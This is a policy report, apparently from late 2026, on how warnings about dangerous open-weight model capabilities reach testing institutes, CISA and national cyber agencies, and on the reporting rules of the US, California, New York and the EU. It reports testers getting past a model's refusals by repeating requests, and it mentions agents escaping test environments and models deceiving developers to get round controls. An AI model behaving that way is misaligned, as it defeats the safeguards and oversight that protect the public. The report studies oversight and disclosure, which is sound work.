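# AI safety institutes, CISA and national cyber agencies as recipients of warnings about dangerous model capabilities

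## What a warning about a released model says, and who receives it

A capability warning is a report that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Such warnings can come from the companies that build models, outside researchers or government testers. Two kinds of public body have reason to want them. AI safety and security institutes, which governments began to set up in 2023, test models. National cyber agencies, which are older, protect networks. Neither can do much about the model itself once its developer has published it.

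### Open weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, lists several good reasons to publish weights: users can keep their data at home, adapt the model to a particular job, pay only for computing, and build on something the provider cannot change or withdraw.

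The developer of a closed model sees the requests users send. It can screen them with a classifier (a second program that flags dangerous requests), ban an account, tighten a safeguard after someone gets round it, or take the model offline. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. The copy does keep its refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often reverse this easily. UK AISI's testers hardly needed to when they tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got round the refusals with a few repeat attempts. The institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

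Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in that the copies cannot be recalled, but their use can still be partly restricted. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which can monitor customers and refuse them service. Moonshot's licence also requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. However, the licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, criminals are unlikely to obey its terms, and smaller models avoid the hardware limit. A warning after release comes too late to change the developer's release plans,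 so it has to prompt action by defenders such as network operators, software maintainers, laboratories, DNA-synthesis companies and health authorities.

### Uplift

A warning's importance depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools and information. Suppose that novices with a search engine and a textbook complete three steps of a ten-step procedure in a week, and similar novices who also have the model complete five. The uplift is two steps, regardless of how the model would score on an exam about the procedure. The baseline rises as other models are released, so if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a new one adds little uplift even though it has the same dangerous capabilities.

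UK AISI's cyber tests do not measure uplift in this strict sense, because the model works alone and is not compared with a group of people working without it. This gap is probably tolerable for cyberattacks, since a program that can finish an intrusion by itself gives a novice most of its ability, but it would be serious in biology, where somebody still has to do the bench work. The institute cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

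### Three kinds of report

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI tested the model jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI that autumn), and they published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks but beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or carrying out offensive operations. The assessment warned of a capability and described no attack or victim. Moonshot has since published the weights, so the warning can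 now be useful only to defenders.

A vulnerability report is narrower because it describes a specific flaw in a specific product, which the maker can fix. The Kimi K3 evaluation shows the difference. The testers used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that draws on 41 flaws found after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Someone who discovers a flaw like these tells Google, Google corrects the code, and users install the update. The evaluation also found that a downloadable model can help turn such flaws into attacks, although Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. No single company can patch that capability away, and the resulting advice, to update faster and expose less to the internet, applies to nearly everyone.

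An indicator of compromise is a trace of an actual attack. A hospital might find that its security software stopped reporting at three in the morning and that a large volume of data was then sent to an unfamiliar address. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to watch for such signs in November 2026, after attackers had begun using agentic offensive frameworks. These frameworks use language-model agents to automate stages of an intrusion. Defenders can search their own records for an indicator the same day they learn of it, but it comes too late to help the first victim.

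Proposals for reporting problems with AI have tended to borrow from the way software flaws are handled. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends a standardised AI flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route each report to the parties it affects. Reports about open-weight models can be routed the same way. Software flaw reporting also assumes that the developer can fix the flaw, which is only partly true of open-weight models because the developer can correct the next version but cannot recall the last one.

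### The recipients

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its name changed after a presidential order of 29 September 2026 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order* recounts. The press was using the new name by 12 October, as in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This report uses "CAISI" for the body under both names.

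UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It tests them on short tasks that isolate one skill and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models attempt a multi-step attack. In its summer post, it estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models are easier for both institutes to test, because they can download them without the developer's consent and run them with safeguards removed. Voluntary agreements matter most for models that are closed or not yet released.

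CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends networks rather than testing models. It protects the networks of federal civilian agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. It can also issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. In its November alert, CISA pointed organisations in general to one of these, Directive 26-04, on which security updates to install first. For private companies, including utilities, this directive is only advice.

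Other countries have national cyber agencies, which are central bodies for cyber defence such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Such an agency usually runs or contains a computer emergency response team (CERT), which takes in reports of attacks, helps victims contain them and warns others who may be attacked next. India's team, CERT-In, issued a warning of this kind in the autumn of 2026, when it told financial and cryptocurrency organisations that one group was attacking them with several AI-powered tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued alerts similar to CISA's by 1 December. All of these warnings responded to attacks already under way, which CERTs have always handled. CERTs are less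 used to warnings about something a model could do when there is no victim yet.

| Body | Tests models | Defends networks | Can give orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Yes | No | No |
| UK AISI | Yes | No | No |
| CISA (US) | Not its main work | Yes | Yes, to federal civilian agencies |
| National cyber agencies and their CERTs | Not their main work | Yes | Depends on national law |

### From report to defender

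The bodies that can check a warning are mostly not the ones that can act on it, so one has to pass it to another. The process has four steps. First, somebody has to receive the warning, which requires a known address and staff who can recognise a serious report. Second, somebody has to verify it by repeating the test, or enough of it to trust the result. Third, somebody has to decide who is in danger, what they should do, and how much to tell them. Fourth, somebody has to distribute the resulting advice in a form that a hospital's two-person IT department can use.

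*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have had Congress give most of this work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm. The bureau would "receive, triage, and distribute" reports of dangerous capabilities, and named agencies would lead the response to each type of threat. "Triage" here covers both verifying a report and deciding how to respond. The two tasks are worth separating because verifying needs computing power and skilled testers, while deciding needs someone who knows which organisations run what and has the standing to advise or order them. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the same proposal, finds that no one is clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI-powered threat, and expects such threats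 to arrive without enough lead time for countermeasures.

Open weights make it harder to decide who should receive a warning. Defenders normally have some time to prepare because attackers don't have the model or don't know what it can do. Once the weights are published, attackers can get the model, and although a public warning reaches the most defenders, attackers can also learn from it what the model can do. If the model is well known and anyone can look up its general abilities, little is left to keep secret, and a public warning is probably better. If the warning concerns a specific biological technique that few people have noticed, sending it to a short list of laboratories and DNA-synthesis companies may do more good than a press release.

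### What a useful warning contains

UK AISI's post is a fair example of how to report a capability. The institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without special tuning. The task was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On average, it stalled at around step 11. A full run cost an estimated $46.

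Each of those details affects what a recipient can do. Knowing the model and version lets a second laboratory test the same model. Open-weight models need careful identification because anyone can retrain one and publish it under another name. A description of the test shows what the result covers. Getting 11 steps into a corporate network, for example, is little evidence of whether a model can attack a water plant's control system. Modifications matter because an unmodified model may refuse a task it knows how to do, so its score is only a lower limit on its capability. AISI thinks its own figures slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

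Reliability and cost belong together in a warning, because an attacker who can try again cares less about the average run than about the chance that one run works. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A hypothetical model that completes an attack one time in ten would have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in twenty runs. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of the length that UK AISI used cost roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty runs would cost about $1,700 with either Claude model and about $24 with DeepSeek. The same one-in-ten success rate can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on the price of a run. Repeated attempts are riskier against real targets than simulated ones, because a failed attempt may alert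 somebody, whereas UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

That limitation matters for identifying who is exposed, the part of a warning that testers are least able to supply. A test result from an unmonitored network applies most directly to organisations that do not monitor their own, such as small hospitals, local governments and firms with no night shift, and a warning could say so. UK AISI's post addresses "cyber defenders" in general and repeats the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security. Being more specific requires knowing which organisations run which systems and how well they guard them, and staff at the cyber agencies are most likely to know this.

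## How warnings reach governments

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and months later its staff discover that a little extra training lets the model guide novices through laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. The novices would fail without the model's help. Nobody has been harmed. As of December 2026, no federal AI law in the United States requires the developer to tell anyone. California requires a report only after certain kinds of incident, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. The European Union comes closest to requiring a warning, though not through its rule on incident reports. The developer can still warn a government voluntarily, but most existing channels suit models that have not been released.

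### Voluntary testing agreements

Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

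The agreements mainly concern access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the newer three provide for pre-deployment evaluations and other research. They also allow testing after deployment, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The 2024 agreements also covered major new models before and after release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

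CAISI doesn't need permission to test public weights, so access after release adds little in the example. It would need the developer's finding: what extra training the staff used, which task they tried, and how novices did without the model. The announcements describe no duty to pass on such a finding and no deadline for doing so. A company whose staff already talk to CAISI's testers before each release will probably mention a serious discovery, and that habit may be more useful than a contract clause. It doesn't help with companies that have no such relationship. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the Chinese companies behind the open-weight models described earlier, are not among the five.

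### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second channel and put the security agencies in charge of it. Section 3 gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, 60 days to produce two things in consultation with NIST and other offices.

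One was a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" against a threshold for concern. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

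Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does, though press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. Defenders benefit from the gap between those two dates, when a utility or a software maintainer could use the model to find its own weaknesses before attackers have it, but the order sets no minimum for that gap. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order also provides no criteria for choosing the partners, and that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days.

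Section 3 rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may therefore decline to take part, or take part and then release the model regardless of what the testers found. The Congressional Research Service expects coverage gaps if major developers don't participate, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

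The government has other means of pressure, including export controls. In June it used them to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This was possible because Anthropic controls access to its models. The episode may also make developers warier of volunteering alarming results, since they now know their models could be taken off the market.

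#### Released and foreign models

Only part of the order can apply to a model whose weights are already public. The benchmarking clause covers "AI models" without qualification, so the NSA could presumably download an open-weight model, run its tests and designate the model as covered. But the procedure for developers to come forward is for models "under development", and its 30-day period runs before a release. The developer in the example has already released its model. The benchmarks also measure only cyber capabilities, so they would not detect the developer's discovery, which concerns biology.

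The order refers to "AI developers" without limiting the term to American ones, so a Chinese company could in principle ask the NSA to examine its next model. That seems very unlikely, and the order provides no way to compel it. The government will mostly have to learn what it can about models like Kimi K3 by testing them itself.

#### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News obtained the same confirmation, but no details of the contents, for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Forlini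 reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

What outsiders know comes largely from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a framework that defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. If this account is accurate, and if "open" includes models whose weights a developer only intends to publish, the framework would miss those models in the month before release, when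 a warning could still change the developer's mind.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests and thresholds secret, because developers could tune their models to stay just under a published threshold, and adversaries could learn what American agencies look for. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because a small company or an academic who finds something worrying cannot look up whether it qualifies, whom to contact or what will happen next. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported two days after the meeting that much about the models, thresholds and partners remained unknown even within the industry.

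### Reports about agents that escape control

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The practices include sharing information about "SI control incidents" (SI is short for super intelligence) and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

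Whether a discovered capability belongs there depends on the word "uninstructed". In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if the operator or an adversary directed it. An agent that breaks out of its test environment without being directed to has caused a control incident. A model that writes a working exploit on request has followed an instruction, so the definition excludes it, along with the model in the example, which helps people who ask. A near-miss must carry a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so that category doesn't fit either. The developer could still send its finding to the same two offices, but the document does not prepare their staff for such a report.

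Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines for an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and for a review by a committee of each company's board by the end of January 2027. An auditor may make it more likely that someone inside the company notices a dangerous capability, but none of the listed milestones is a report to the government.

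### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

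The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Two more are death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

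The developer in the example has discovered none of these. It is slightly odd that the duty to report begins only when the risk turns into harm, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk fits the case well. The definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Two other provisions come closer to covering the example. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These assessments do not cover strangers using downloaded weights. The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks. If they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the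 public health or safety" from such a risk, they may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. An employee could plausibly use this protection to report the discovery in the example, but the law does not require the company to report it.

The law's compute threshold also excludes models that needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if they have dangerous capabilities. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving these models. Members of the public can report to the same office, but only about critical safety incidents. The definitions don't limit the law to American companies, though California would have trouble enforcing a penalty against a developer with no presence in the United States.

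New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. After amendments in early 2026, the act follows California's definitions closely, so it treats a discovered capability the same way. The version that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, was somewhat broader because it also covered certain events, such as theft or malicious use of the weights, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That version still required something to happen to the model, so a test result alone would not clearly have been enough. Both state laws may also prove temporary, since a bipartisan draft in Congress, noted by the law firm Pillsbury in June 2026, would suspend certain state AI laws for a time.

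### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The reporting duty applies to any such model placed on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. The act exempts models whose weights are published under a free licence from some of its other rules, but not if they have systemic risk. On paper, the provider of a Chinese open-weight model above the threshold has the same duty to report incidents as the provider of a closed American one.

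A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" is broad enough that it would probably cover a poisoning that somebody planned with a model's help. The harm has to occur, however, so a laboratory finding that leads to no such harm is not a serious incident.

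Other parts of the European rules do cover the example. Article 55 also obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, even before any incident occurs. The voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, spells out what this involves. A signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, it must update the report and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of completing it. Discovering that a released model gives novices real help with a pathogen would surely undermine most such justifications. For actual incidents, the code sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm.

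Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can do this before anyone has been harmed and without the developer's cooperation. The alert is the legal channel best suited to an open-weight model from a foreign company, because panel members can examine the weights themselves. A researcher who is not on the panel would have to persuade its members or write to the AI Office without that formal standing.

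The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the example, the Commission could make the developer take down its own download page and hand over its test results, but its strongest powers work best on companies that still hold the model, as do the American export controls.

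| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Timing | Dangerous uplift found in published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Five developers, to CAISI | Voluntary | Can be shared; no announced duty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of models in progress, to the NSA and other agencies | Voluntary; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Outside the procedure |
| Practices of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test agents, to CAISI and the NSA | Voluntary | Only if an agent acts uninstructed |
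| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Generally only after harm |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Generally only after harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Not an incident; signatories to the code probably must update their risk report |

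### Coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest proposal for a channel designed around capability warnings, and it predates most of these rules. It draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and adapts the procedure security researchers use to report software flaws. It defines a "dual-use" capability as one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, though the capability may also help defenders. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's plan for the Bureau of Industry and Security, described earlier, is a shorter version of the same idea.

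Under the proposal, whoever discovers a dangerous capability reports it to a single coordinator, preferably a government office. The finder could be a developer's employee, a contracted tester, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. The coordinator sorts the reports and forwards the serious ones to a standing working group for that type of risk. The group's lead agency verifies the finding and organises the response. CISA would lead on cyberattacks and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons, while the coordinator would handle risks that no agency owns, such as a model that can act and spread on its own. If hundreds of lives might be at stake, the president and the National Security Council would be notified.

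A report would identify the developer and the model, and describe the tests, their results and any safeguards planned or in place. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, since these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest ranking the reports with a scheme like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts flaws by the response they call for, from tracking a flaw to acting on it.

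The paper estimates that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It expects most of the early reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. That seems a fair assumption for closed models but a weaker one for open-weight models, because anyone who retrains a published model may find a capability that its developer missed. The paper does expect a larger volume of less credible reports from the public, and proposes letting known experts sign theirs electronically so that staff read them first.

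The coordinator would accept a report from the developer in the example, which already makes the proposal better than the American channels. Responding to the report would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can get ahead of a capability only while malicious actors either don't know about it or can't get a model that has it. With the weights public, the working group would have to rely on keeping the capability secret while it asked DNA-synthesis companies to tighten their screening and got vaccine researchers started. Several of the proposal's other remedies, such as restricting users' access or pausing deployment, are designed for a model that the developer still controls.

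The proposal itself raises most of the objections. Companies worry that the government will leak what they send, that competitors will learn their secrets, or that a frank report will draw scrutiny from regulators. Independent researchers might break the law by testing for dangerous capabilities. Prompting a model into inferring nuclear secrets might violate the Atomic Energy Act, and proving that a model can design a controlled substance might involve making it. The proposal recommends exemptions from freedom-of-information requests, protection for whistleblowers, and legal safeguards modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. These would reduce the legal risks, but an office that keeps descriptions of every known dangerous capability would also be an attractive target for spies. The proposal therefore calls for very strong security, and the Congressional Research Service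 sees a similar danger in the data that agencies will collect under Executive Order 14409.

Defining what to report may be harder to solve. Many of the experts interviewed considered existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. If the definition is vague and the law penalizes failure to report, companies will report everything to be safe and overwhelm the office, but if reporting is voluntary, they may send very little. Thresholds would help, but capabilities can also grow in small steps, none of which looks like an emergency. For that reason, several of the experts wanted the government to monitor models continuously, which requires much more than receiving reports.

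Governments have since built parts of this system. CAISI now does some of the testing that the proposal wanted Congress to fund, and SB 53 protects some of the employees who had no protection in 2024. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that grew out of Executive Order 14409, is structured as a coordinator but handles software vulnerabilities, so it has no obvious place for reports about what a model can do. President Trump ended an earlier reporting requirement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he rescinded Executive Order 14110. That order, issued in October 2023, had required companies to report certain test results for the most powerful models to the Commerce Department.

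OpenAI called in June 2026 for a binding national framework with mandatory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Such testing might have caught the capability in the example before the developer released the weights. If it had not, the developer would still have needed an office responsible for receiving its warning and a lead agency that had already agreed to act on it, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

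## What the US testing centre can check and whom it can tell

CAISI is probably the best-equipped civilian office in the US government for checking a warning about a model whose weights are public. Its staff can download the weights, run the model on rented computers and find out within a few weeks whether it does what the warning claims. They cannot make anyone act on their findings, and since June 2026 White House officials have had a say in whether they may publish them.

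### Legal footing

The Biden administration set up CAISI within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, according to NIST. It relies on NIST's general authority to do research on measurement and standards. The Commerce Secretary and the White House set its specific tasks and can change them without asking Congress.

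This footing gives CAISI no power to demand information, delay a release or order a fix. In the earlier example, where a developer's published model turns out to guide novices through work on a pathogen, CAISI could ask for the extra training data and the records of the novices' attempts, but the developer could refuse. CAISI could also tell other agencies what it had found, but they could ignore it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI's staff.

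The mandate on CAISI's website is still broad. Besides testing, NIST asks it to examine foreign models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later) and to work on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. CAISI must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Promoting American technology in this way could conflict with publishing bad news about an American model. Some lawmakers have a similar worry about the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reports that they have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State.

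CAISI's mandate does not include alerting network operators, laboratories or hospitals. These organisations learn of its findings only if they read a published report or another agency passes the findings on.

### What it takes to test open weights

CAISI can test published weights without anyone's permission, but it needs computers to run them on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that its staff downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, and ran them on cloud servers under CAISI's control. They avoided online services run by the developers or outside hosts, which might have given different results. This also meant they didn't have to send unpublished test questions to a Chinese company. A badly configured model can look much weaker than it is, so the staff first checked their set-up by reproducing two scores Z.ai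 had reported for GLM-5.2.

The largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's compressed weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take ten of the Nvidia H200 chips that CAISI has used for other models. Early in 2026 NIST published a "sources sought" notice, a request for information before a government purchase, to find companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI. Hansen reports in MeriTalk that NIST wanted hosts that could set up a newly released model quickly, prove it was running accurately, expand capacity at short notice and retain none of the data. NIST hoped to award a contract by the end of June.

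UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had published the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" allowed only a selection of the usual cyber tests. Testing before publication gave defenders a few days' notice but produced a less complete assessment.

Testing a public model on public software flaws requires no security clearance, and Hansen's list of requirements doesn't include one. Examiners need clearances when the test itself is secret. An examiner judging whether a model has got a detail of weapon design right, for instance, may need to know the correct answer, which may be classified. Cleared staff would also have to handle anything that feeds into the classified process under Executive Order 14409. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so for secret ones it has to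 work with agencies that hold the information.

To check the pathogen warning, CAISI would also have to retrain the model, since the danger appeared only after extra training, and then find novices and a laboratory or some safe substitute for the real procedure. A government could do this, but it is much more work than running a set of benchmarks. CAISI's published work on GLM-5.2 was more limited and did not test any version with its built-in refusals removed.

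### Other agencies in the tests

CAISI oversees Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), the group that brings other agencies into the testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the group's members and describes it as designed for rapid response. TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it plans to use.

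The members supply some of what CAISI lacks. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and other national security resources, the National Institutes of Health have expertise in biology, and the NSA has expertise in how foreign hackers work. If one member receives a warning about an open-weight model, all of them can test the same downloaded copy.

TRAINS is also CAISI's shortest route to defenders, because it includes staff from the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA. If the group confirms that a model can break into a type of network, those staff already know. Whether and when they tell CISA depends on them, since the public descriptions of TRAINS include no duty to pass on a finding and no deadline.

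### What the evaluations have found

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The two most detailed recent evaluations cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and both rely on tests with a definite right answer.

In ExploitBench, the benchmark built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the model receives a flawed copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It can capture sixteen flags, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and its score is the share it captures. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text.

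| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No score | 32% (estimated) |

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to nine benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

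To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI borrows a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model completes the task is

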